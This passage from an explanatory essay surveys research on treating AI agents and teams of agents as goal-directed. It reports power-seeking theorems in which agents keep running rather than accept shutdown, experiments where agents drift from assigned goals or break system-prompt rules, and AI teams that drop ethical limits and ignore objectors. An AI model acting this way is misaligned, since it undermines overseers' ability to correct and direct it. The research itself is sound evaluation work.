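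He adds, with less argument, that the target may differ from the one the developers trained for. Early humans behaved as if they wanted to pass on as many genes as possible. Birth control later showed that people wanted other things, such as good meals and company, which used to lead to passing on more genes. Likewise, an agent trained to fix bugs may steer towards passing tests instead.

Critics of the essay deny that a system needs lasting wants to complete long tasks. An author can plant foreshadowing in a series of novels by deciding what will happen, writing it down and adding hints later, all of which seem to be ordinary steps. Similarly, a language model could answer the question "what should I do next to achieve X, given this new obstacle?" each time the harness prompts it. The model would then have no goal of its own, because the harness supplies X and a person can replace it by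 editing one line.

Defenders of the single-goal model answer that the language model and harness together still have X as their goal, even if X is easy to change. Both sides can be right, because they count different things as the agent. The single-goal model fits the combined system and predicts that it will steer towards whatever X currently is. It gives no reason to expect the system to resist when someone edits X.

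Another objection is that some long tasks contain few surprises. An engineer may spend months designing a machine without anything unexpected disrupting the plan. If so, the time a human needs for a task is a poor measure of how much wanting it requires, and the number of unexpected obstacles is a better one.

A critical review published with Soares's essay accepts the link between long tasks and wanting but argues that it doesn't show disaster is likely. A system could want to finish a job but want to act with integrity more, so that it chooses integrity when the two conflict. Developers might also build the system so that its wanting doesn't extend to treachery, or keep people in the loop and avoid fully autonomous systems. The first possibility matters most here because an observer who models such an agent as wanting only to finish the job will predict its behavior badly whenever finishing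 would require deceiving someone.

### What an agent must know to reach distant goals

A model of an agent needs to describe what the agent knows as well as what it wants. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works, in the sense that one can calculate the environment's approximate transition probabilities from the agent's policy.

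The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state, and the transition probabilities never change. Its policy takes a history and a goal and returns an action, with no randomness. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

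Richens and colleagues recover a probability by offering the agent a kind of bet. Suppose the bug-fixer will run an unreliable test ten times, returning to the same state before each run. It can achieve its goal either by getting at most r passes or by getting more than r, and its actions reveal which it is aiming for. If the test passes with probability 0.3, there is a 62% chance of more than two passes but only a 35% chance of more than three. A competent agent will therefore aim for "more than r" when r is 2 and for "at most r" when r is 3.

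The agent's switching point puts the probability between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 runs, the agent would switch at 30, which narrows the range to between about 0.296 and 0.306. An agent that couldn't tell these cases apart would lose some of its bets, so an agent's success across many such goals is evidence of what it has learned. A competent but imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

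For any agent that meets the conditions, the error in the recovered probability P is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.24 at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Greater depth can also make up for low reliability. An agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible agent at depth 1,001 must model the probability about as precisely as the agent with δ = 0.1 does at depth 101.

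Rare events are an exception. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the limit at depth 101 is about 0.005, five times the true value. An agent can therefore meet the standard without having learned that a server loses data once in every thousand saves.

The theorem does not cover agents that look only one step ahead, because its formula divides by zero at n = 1. If a goal has to come true immediately after the next action, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to achieve it. It makes the same choice whether the two available actions work 90% and 10% of the time or 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove separately that no procedure can recover these probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the policy is optimal.

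In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents violated the theorem's main assumption because at every depth there were some goals they never achieved. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

This result makes it more reasonable to predict a long-horizon agent's behavior by assuming that it knows its environment, but it doesn't show that the agent has one stable goal. The goal is an input to the policy, and the proof relies on the agent pursuing each new goal it is given. The theorem also doesn't show whether the agent uses its knowledge to plan. Depth counts subgoals, so a task with one distant subgoal has a depth of 1 even if reaching it takes a year.

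Two later papers bring the setting closer to real agents. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) starts from the fact that no general agent performs equally well on everything, and ties each transition probability to the goals that depend on it. An agent that reliably fixes database bugs but not time zone bugs would then have an accurate model only of databases. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that isn't told which task it faces and sees only its own history. Its knowledge of the world must then be in its memory, where a bad summary can damage it.

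### When distant goals favour keeping options open

If an agent plans far enough ahead, an observer may be able to predict some of its behaviour without knowing its goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to move towards states that keep more long-run outcomes available. They measure an agent's power in a state by how much reward it could obtain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

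Suppose the bug-fixer can allow a shutdown, which leads permanently to outcome A, or keep running, which lets it choose between outcomes B and C. There are six ways to rank three outcomes, and B or C comes first in four of them. An agent that cares only about the long run will therefore keep running under two thirds of the rankings. If it could choose among nine outcomes by running, instead of two, it would keep running under 90% of the rankings.

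Whether an agent prefers to keep running depends on its discount factor γ. If it cares only about the very next step, neither being shut down nor continuing to run is better on average. For an agent that also values later steps, suppose that being shut down is worth 0.6 per step, while continuing to run earns nothing on the first step and 1 per step afterwards. The totals are 0.6/(1 − γ) and γ/(1 − γ), so the agent keeps running only if γ is above 0.6. Turner and colleagues' broadest result accordingly concerns agents with discount factors close to 1. For other discount factors, they require a stricter symmetry between the two sides of the choice.

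The main objection is that trained systems don't follow optimal policies. Training searches the policies a neural network can represent, guided by a limited set of tasks, and stops long before the optimum. Developers also don't pick reward functions at random, so the share of reward functions that favor seeking power isn't the probability that a real system will seek it. A follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drops the assumption of optimality and finds similar tendencies in any decision procedure that one can redirect towards different outcomes by suitably changing its parameters. Whether language model training is such a procedure remains an empirical question. The theorems are a good reason to check how long-horizon agents respond to shutdown, but only weak evidence of what the agents will do.

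### Do errors become more random on longer tasks?

Soares's argument concerns systems that succeed. When a system fails at a long task, its failures could still point consistently towards some other goal, or they could vary from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of failure is more common by giving the same model the same question many times, usually at least 30. They divide its average error into two parts:

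error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that always picks the same wrong option has an error-incoherence of 0, because all of its error comes from bias.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, software repairs from the SWE-bench benchmark, and questions about AI safety. They also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

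In every setting, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although both halves were about equally accurate. However, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for all except Sonnet 4.

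Results for model size were mixed. Errors from larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and equally or more incoherent on the hardest, though the trend for hard questions was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as networks grew. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

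Averaging several independent answers divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves bias unchanged. If variance makes up 75% of a model's error, averaging ten answers reduces it to about 23% of the remaining error. But an agent can't average away variance in an action it has already taken, such as emailing a customer.

When a test is scored pass or fail, an agent that fails less often oddly gets a higher error-incoherence score. If an agent fails a software test with probability e, its error on that test is e, its squared bias is e² and its variance is e(1 − e). Its error-incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is then 1 − e. An agent that fails one run in ten therefore scores 0.9, while one that fails half the time scores 0.5.

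RobertM makes a similar objection in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, arguing that a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would be extremely "incoherent" while almost never making a mistake. He also objects to the claims about size, noting that for Gemma 3, another family of models in the study, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. He sees no basis for extrapolating from these results to superintelligent systems. In reply, one of the researchers agreed that the name had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes error-incoherence's relationship with model size as inconsistent and its relationship with length as their most robust finding.

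Even that finding has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one. The questions themselves would then make answers more varied on longer attempts, whichever model was answering. This is a serious alternative for multiple-choice tests, but it's less clear how it would apply to software repairs.

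METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 gave a quite different result. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the two-hour tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it failed half the time on the mixed tasks, variance between runs would make up only a sixth of its total error. The two results can both be right, because METR gives each run a single score, so an agent that failed a task six times in six different ways would still count as failing consistently.

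For an agent model, the larger problem is that neither bias nor variance corresponds neatly to a goal. A model that always fails the same test may lack a skill, which produces bias without any wrong goal. An agent can also pursue the same goal in two runs and get different results by luck, which produces variance. Comparing separate runs also can't show whether an agent kept to one goal within a run.

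Consistent actions are also different from consistent goals. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) scored how similarly each agent behaved across different tasks. GPT-4o solved 25% of its tasks with a consistency score of 0.81, while an agent based on Llama-405B solved 26% with a score of 0.07. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents that repeated nearly the same actions on every attempt at a task were right 82–87% of the time, compared with 41–65% for those that varied their actions most. But on hard tasks the relationship reversed for three of four models, and agents that always did the same thing were often wrong every time. An agent that steers around obstacles should change its actions when the obstacles change, so a low score for repeated actions is weak evidence against Soares.

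Evidence from much longer runs supports the idea that failures are erratic. In Vending-Bench, an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model in some runs falls into a loop of strange behaviour and rarely recovers. These breakdowns have no clear connection to the context window filling up. Describing the agent as pursuing a single goal would predict the profitable runs well but none of the breakdowns.

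### Pressure to change goals

To test whether an agent keeps its goal within a run, researchers need a task in which two goals require different actions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context), they told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock suited one goal or the other.

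The researchers tried to induce drift in two ways. Under adversarial pressure, the agent received news stories and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as complaints from investors about poor returns, but none contained an instruction to switch. In the goal-switching version, the agent had to pursue profits temporarily, as a step towards its environmental goal, and return to that goal once the fund reached a certain size. Some runs combined both methods.

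One drift score measures how much less of its available budget the agent puts into the right stocks than it does in a run without pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. A second score measures drift through inaction, when the agent fails to sell the stocks it bought for the temporary goal.

All four models drifted under pressure when the prompt only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. Telling the agent to ignore everything else greatly reduced drift. Pressure caused the most drift when it appealed to helpfulness or harm avoidance, which developers train into models.

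In the goal-switching runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least from its goal. It never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens of pursuing profit. It did sometimes fail to sell a few stocks it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action.

Arike and colleagues then tested why longer temporary phases caused more drift. They replaced the whole phase with one equally long message repeating a single token. Most models drifted much less, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of these replies. This suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern their record contains, much as a record full of errors leads some models to make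 more. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It scored the agent's current holdings instead of its cumulative purchases, so an agent that returned to its goal could get back to a score of zero. Under the original pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

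The result changed when a newer model took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from its assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, usually further. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting tended to identify the right goal but had trouble following it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so after a long goal-switching run by GPT-4o mini.

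Many of the other models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required the agent to use its whole budget, including existing holdings. Some of this drift may have been confusion about the instructions. GPT-5-mini often kept old stocks when the prompt omitted that requirement, but followed the goal consistently when the prompt included it.

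The effect also varied with the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients first despite pressure to rank patients by medical need. Most models recovered from a drifting predecessor much better there than in the investment task. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than managing a portfolio.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ordinary programming work. Each run contained 12 requests, and the system prompt imposed a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. Comments in the code then gave reasons to break the rule. When the rule required GPT-5 mini to skip a security check to save time, the model obeyed at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in every run. When the rule favoured security over speed, the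 model almost never broke it.

GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same one-sidedness in a test that set privacy against usefulness, drifting only towards privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted towards usefulness when comments complained that anonymous data were less accurate. The study used three small codebases and forced a yes-or-no choice each time, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to ordinary work. These limits don't as easily explain the difference between the two directions, because Saebo and colleagues used the same codebase for both directions in each comparison.

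### Changed, forgotten or never adopted

A drift score shows that behaviour moved away from the assigned goal, but not why. The agent may have acquired a new goal, lost track of the old one, or been pursuing something else from the start. These explanations predict different behaviour in further tests.

| What happened | What an evaluator would observe | Consequence for the single-goal model |
|---|---|---|
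| The agent's goal changed | It follows the assigned goal at first. Later it works around obstacles to the new goal, even after the pressure stops and someone reminds it of the old one | The model needs a rule for when goals change |
| The agent forgot its goal | A reminder just before the decision restores the original behaviour, even if the pressure continues | One goal is enough if the model also tracks what the agent remembers of it |
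| The agent never had the assigned goal | It favours the same side whenever the two goals conflict, including at the start and after a reminder | One goal is enough, but the observer has to find the right one |

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes the reminder test for failures on long tasks and predicts that forgetting will explain most of them. Nobody has yet run the test in this form on the drift experiments. A reminder is also a new instruction, so it might return an agent to its original goal even if that goal had changed. An evaluator could check this by removing the reminder and seeing whether the agent returns to the new goal while the original instructions are still in its context.

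The existing results are evidence against simple forgetting as a general explanation for drift. Repeated tokens put just as much text between the agent and its instructions but caused little drift, and several of the newer models identified the right goal and still failed to follow it. Forgetting is more plausible after compaction, which Chen and colleagues also name as a cause of drift, because the instructions may no longer be in the context.

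A changed goal better explains some of the older models' answers. At the end of each combined run, Arike and colleagues asked the agent what its goal was. GPT-4o mini named a goal close to the competing one in most runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. But an agent that has been buying polluting stocks may infer its goal from those purchases when asked, so its answer is weaker evidence of a changed goal than watching it overcome a new obstacle would be.

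The coding agents' one-sided drift suggests they had a goal from the start. That would agree with Soares's claim that a system can pursue a target other than the one people gave it. But GPT-5 mini followed the speed rule at first, and a fixed preference for security should have led it to break the rule on the first request.

The agent could still have had one fixed goal if its beliefs changed. Suppose it wants to follow instructions unless the security risk is serious, and each new comment makes a serious risk seem more likely. It will obey until the evidence passes some threshold, as a POMDP agent with a constant reward would. To test this, an evaluator could present all the comments before the first request. If the agent breaks the rule immediately, it was responding to evidence. If it still takes nine requests to break the rule, something about the length of the run matters. Saebo and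 colleagues found that violations tended to increase as the run went on, but the pressure in their design increased too.

Inherited drift is the hardest case for the single-goal model. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues let a model pursue profits for 15 steps and then rewrote its system prompt to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. They seem to have inferred what to do partly from the record of their earlier actions. Forgetting doesn't explain the result, because the new goal was in their context. A lasting preference for profits doesn't explain it on its own either, because other runs with the same models went differently. To predict such an agent, an observer needs the record as well as the instructions. When several agents work from one record, a goal that one picked up can become the next one's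 goal.

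## When can an organisation of agents be treated as one agent?

Suppose a team of agents now maintains the calendar program. Some fix bugs, one reviews their work, and another decides what to release. People talk about such a team as if it were a single agent, as in "the team thinks the database is ready". If describing the team this way predicts what it does, the team is a collective agent, and one short agent model can replace separate models of its members. But a team can hold contradictory views even if each member's views are consistent.

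### Majorities that contradict one another

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows how this happens when a group votes on connected questions. Suppose three agents vote on whether the new database is ready (P), whether the new phone app is ready (Q), and whether both are ready (P and Q). The team will release the new version only if both are ready.

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
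| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. An observer can't tell what the team believes about the release from its members' beliefs alone. The team will release the new version if it votes on P and Q separately and draws the conclusion, but not if it votes on the release directly.

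The problem extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit prove that no voting method can always produce a complete and consistent set of answers, including everything that follows from them, if it must work for every combination of consistent individual views, give every member equal weight, and treat every question in the same way.

The table is enough to prove this for three agents. P, Q and "not both" have two supporters each, so a method that treats agents and questions equally must accept all three statements or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it accepts none, it must accept "P and Q" to give a complete set of answers, which contradicts its rejection of P.

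Groups can avoid the dilemma if they give something up, either by letting one member decide everything or by voting only on the parts and deriving the rest. Majority voting also works if the members can be ordered from cautious to bold so that the supporters of any statement are all at one end. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the middle member on every question.

Another method is to accept a statement only if more than (k − 1)/k of the members support it, where k is the number of questions. With three questions, fewer than a third of the members reject each accepted statement, so at least one member accepts them all. Since that member's views are consistent, the group's accepted statements are too. But in a team of three the rule requires unanimity, and the team in the table would reach no conclusions.

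A long-running group can face the dilemma without voting on three questions at once. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to vote on cutting other spending, and its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide. To predict such a group, an observer needs to know the order of the questions and what the group does when a new majority conflicts with an earlier one.

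### One reward, separate observations

Agents on a team may also see different things. The decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP) is the standard extension of the POMDP to this case. It has one hidden state and one reward, which all the agents share, but each agent receives its own observations and chooses its own actions. The next state and the reward depend on everyone's actions together. Each agent has a local policy, which maps its own history of observations to its next action. (The managers and workers of feudal reinforcement learning, by contrast, are parts of one learner.)

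If every agent always sees what the others see, the team is equivalent to one agent that chooses everyone's actions. Otherwise, planning becomes much harder. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) compares the three models for tasks with a fixed number of steps. MDPs can be solved in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Exact methods for POMDPs take exponential time in the worst case. The paper proves that no polynomial-time method exists for Dec-POMDPs, even with only two agents, and shows that the worst case probably takes doubly exponential time. For a problem of size n = 20, an exponential function such as 2ⁿ is about a million, while a doubly exponential one, 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, has more than 300,000 digits.

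The proof uses a puzzle that shows why the problem is hard. Two agents each see the position of one square on an enormous grid, and each must name a tile for its square without talking to the other. They lose if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't fit together for neighbouring squares. A single agent that saw both positions would only have to find two suitable tiles, but two separate agents need a plan for the whole grid because neither knows which square the other has.

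The problem gets easier when agents don't affect one another's work. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that it becomes NP-complete when each agent's actions and observations are independent of the others' and the agents' observations together reveal the whole state. That is still hard, but far easier than the general case.

These results concern the best possible plan, which real teams don't have to find. But they make it less reasonable to predict what a team will do by assuming that the team acts optimally. That assumption is already doubtful for one agent with limited memory, and for a team it would also require each agent to account for everything the others might have seen.

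### A causal test for a collective agent

A team with a shared reward and a good plan would look like one agent, but many groups have neither. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a more general test, which compares a detailed model of the group with a simpler model that treats it as one agent.

The detailed model is a causal game, a diagram of decisions, chance events and utilities with arrows showing which affect which. Each of these variables has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. An experimenter can change one mechanism, such as how much reward each state gives, and see which policies change in response.

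A decision-maker counts as an agent with a particular utility if its policy responds rationally to that utility however the other mechanisms are set. Responding rationally usually means choosing whatever has the highest expected utility. As in the tests for individual agents, any decision-maker would pass this test with a constant utility. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if some change in the other mechanisms makes it change its policy.

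The modeller then builds the simpler model by matching each of its variables to one or more variables in the detailed model, and specifying how to translate both their values and the experimenter's interventions. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if translating an intervention and then running the simpler model always gives the same probabilities as intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result. If the simpler model is valid and contains a single rational agent in place of the group, the group is a collective agent.

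Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. An actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor maximises the critic's prediction and the critic minimises its own prediction error, so neither maximises reward, although the whole system does.

Suppose action A leads to a good state 70% of the time and action B 20% of the time, and both otherwise lead to a bad state. The good state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the bad state with probability 0.1. The critic's most accurate predictions of reward are 0.66 for A and 0.26 for B, so the actor chooses A. If an experimenter swaps the two states' reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.34 and 0.74, and the actor switches to B. A single agent that maximised reward would also choose A before the swap and B after it. Jørgensen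 and colleagues prove that the actor's choices match such an agent's whatever the probabilities.

Kenton and colleagues had suggested that one could view this system as a single agent, but hadn't explained why. The proof also solves a puzzle about incentives. A standard analysis suggests that neither of the two parts has an incentive to influence the state, although the whole system clearly does.

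The single-agent model doesn't include the critic, so it can't be used to predict what happens when someone tampers with the critic. If an experimenter forces the critic to rate B above A, the system will choose B even when A earns more.

### Shared goals and fixed parts

Having the same goal isn't enough to make two agents a collective agent. Suppose two coding agents each choose between an old and a new date library. Each gets a reward of 2 if they both choose the new one, 1 if they both choose the old one, and 0 if they choose differently. A single agent making both choices would always pick the new library for both. But if each agent chooses the best response to the other's choice, they can get stuck with the old one, because switching alone would reduce the reward from 1 to 0.

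Jørgensen and colleagues show that the pair does become a collective agent if each member chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt. An observer therefore has to know how the members reason about one another as well as what they want. Language-model agents built from the same model might predict each other more easily, but whether they choose this way is an empirical question.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent in a simpler model if the policies behind its decision never respond to changes in other mechanisms. This holds as long as every intervention in the simpler model corresponds to one in the detailed model and the simpler model doesn't merge different inputs to the decision.

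The condition about inputs matters because merging inputs can make a fixed rule look adaptive. Suppose a script repairs the database when the database test fails and the app when the app test fails. If the simpler model records only "a test failed", the script will seem to change its policy whenever a different test starts failing more often, even though it follows one rule throughout in the detailed model.

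The result could help show that a safety system works as intended. In AI safety via debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth, but this may fail if they secretly work together. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using results like this to rule out such collusion. The result would be hard to apply to language models, though, because whether their policies are fixed depends on how the modeller defines a policy, as it did for the bug-fixer.

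### How well a country behaves like a voter

Exact abstractions are rare, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how closely a single-agent model fits a group. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and a citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. Pollution therefore benefits a country's citizens up to a point, and world pollution harms everyone.

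The researchers then reduced some citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how each country's pollution would change. The single-agent model gave each country one utility of the same form and used a neural network to work out how the changes in its citizens' tastes affected that utility. The researchers compared the model's errors with those of a forecast that assumed no change.

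| Voting rule | Error of the single-agent model | Error of forecasting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, payments make it worthwhile for citizens to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as each citizen's own, so the single-agent model had to fit, apart from estimation error. The median result is more interesting because the model still removed 89% of the error, even though nothing guaranteed that it would fit.

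With a random dictator, a citizen chosen by lot makes each decision for the whole country. Each decision is as consistent as the citizen who makes it, but the next decision may reflect quite different preferences. List and Pettit's solution works because the same member makes every decision.

This experiment is a proof of concept with unusually convenient voters, who differ only moderately and vote on a single quantity. On a single scale, there is always a middle voter for the majority to agree with. A team that has to decide about a database, an app and a release date may not have one, so the good result for median voting is probably weak evidence about such teams.

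### What the unitary model misses in governments and firms

Researchers studying human organisations faced the same problem long before teams of AI agents existed. In his 1971 book on the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison used three models to explain the same events.

Allison's first model treats a government as a unitary actor that chooses the best way to reach its goals. It plausibly explains the Soviet Union's decision to put missiles in Cuba in 1962 as a quick way to offset the American lead in long-range missiles. But it doesn't easily explain why Soviet crews didn't camouflage the launch sites, when the plan depended on secrecy.

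In Allison's organisational model, government actions are mostly the output of routines. For example, Soviet crews in Cuba built missile sites the way they had built them at home, where they had no need to hide them. The model predicts that an organisation will keep doing roughly what its procedures made it do before, even when they don't fit the situation. A team of coding agents might run its full two-day release checklist while an attacker is exploiting a flaw that takes one line to fix.

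His remaining model explains decisions as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs, interests and influence. The United States responded to the missiles with a naval blockade, which emerged from days of argument among President Kennedy's advisers, several of whom had wanted an air strike. Bargaining can produce an outcome that no participant would have chosen alone, and the outcome can depend on who attends the meeting. On a coding team, giving the reviewer a veto could change what gets released even if nobody learns anything new about the program.

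Richard Cyert and James March made a similar argument in their 1963 book on the behaviour of firms. Economists usually assumed that a firm maximises profit. Cyert and March described it as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who never fully settle what the firm is for. They agree on targets for things like sales, stock and profit, but these can conflict, so the firm attends to them one at a time. It looks for new solutions mainly after missing a target, and starts its search close to the problem.

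This is Simon's satisficing applied to a group, and it predicts shifts in priorities that a model with a single fixed goal doesn't. After a data leak, a calendar team might work only on security until complaints about missing features pile up, and then neglect security again. An observer who saw only one of these periods would get the team's goal wrong.

A unitary model can still be good enough when the question is broad and outside pressure leaves few sensible options. For example, if the price of computing doubles, most firms will use less of it, regardless of how well their departments cooperate. A researcher can test the model by changing who reports to whom, or who is responsible for what, while keeping the organisation's goal and information the same. If the organisation is effectively one agent, its behaviour should not change.

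### Sixteen agents and one compiler

Such tests are much cheaper to run on AI teams than on governments. Early teams often failed for organisational reasons. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks and found that they often did little better than single agents. The paper identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the results. For example, one agent might ignore what another had told it, which a model of the team as one agent cannot represent.

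Cemri and colleagues also got better results by reorganising teams without changing the language model. They studied models from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the failure rates are out of date. But it is still unsettled whether teams help. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and highly dependent on the task, and *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) treats it as an open question when a team beats one strong model with tools.

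In a project from February 2026, a more capable team of 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Carlini, who ran the project, reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and almost 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler could build the Linux operating system's kernel for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of most test suites. Its limits included the slow code it produced and its need to call an existing compiler, GCC, for one part of the Linux build. The compiler expert Chris Lattner compares it to "a competent textbook implementation" in a review quoted in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*.

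No agent was in charge. Each worked on its own copy of the code and chose its next task, usually the most obvious remaining problem. To claim a task, it wrote a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second pick another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' and a new session began with no memory of the old one.

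This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass. An observer could have predicted the project's progress by imagining one agent that wanted to pass the tests and could work on 16 of them at once. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is effectively a single large test. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one. The single-agent description no longer predicted the project's progress, even though the goal and the language model hadn't changed.

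Carlini fixed this by changing the task. A new test compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only a random selection of files with the team's compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve those files, so each agent could look for a different bug. In Dec-POMDP terms, this made the agents' work closer to independent, though not fully. Some pairs of files failed together but worked separately, and the agents had to find those pairs afterwards.

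Some of the team's behaviour also fits Allison's organisational model better than the unitary one. Agents often rewrote functions that already existed in the code, so Carlini gave one agent the job of merging duplicates. New features frequently broke old ones until he added stricter automatic tests. But a single agent with a poor memory could make both mistakes, and Carlini didn't run one on the same project for comparison.

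### Do teams behave as their members would?

A team made up of copies of one model may not act as that model would act alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using 12 tasks where business success conflicts with ethics. In ten of them, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, such as a bank that wanted to make more money from loans. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender or a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

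With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the consultancy teams scored 0.55 higher on business and 0.48 lower on ethics. Single agents refused more requests, but this accounted for only about 22% of the ethics gap. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

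The transcripts suggest two reasons. When a manager divided up the work, agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections considered only their own part, and ethical limits that nobody had written into the subtask disappeared. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but other agents ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them. The final proposal therefore came from the agents who were willing to continue. This process combined the agents' judgments, although nobody designed it to, and it gave no weight to objections.

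The gap isn't universal. With Opus 4.5, it almost vanished in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but was as large as before in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no overall gap for two GPT models, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics either way and GPT-5-mini had trouble working in a team at all. Group discussion can also change judgments without any division of labour. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that groups of three models discussing moral dilemmas were more utilitarian than individual models.

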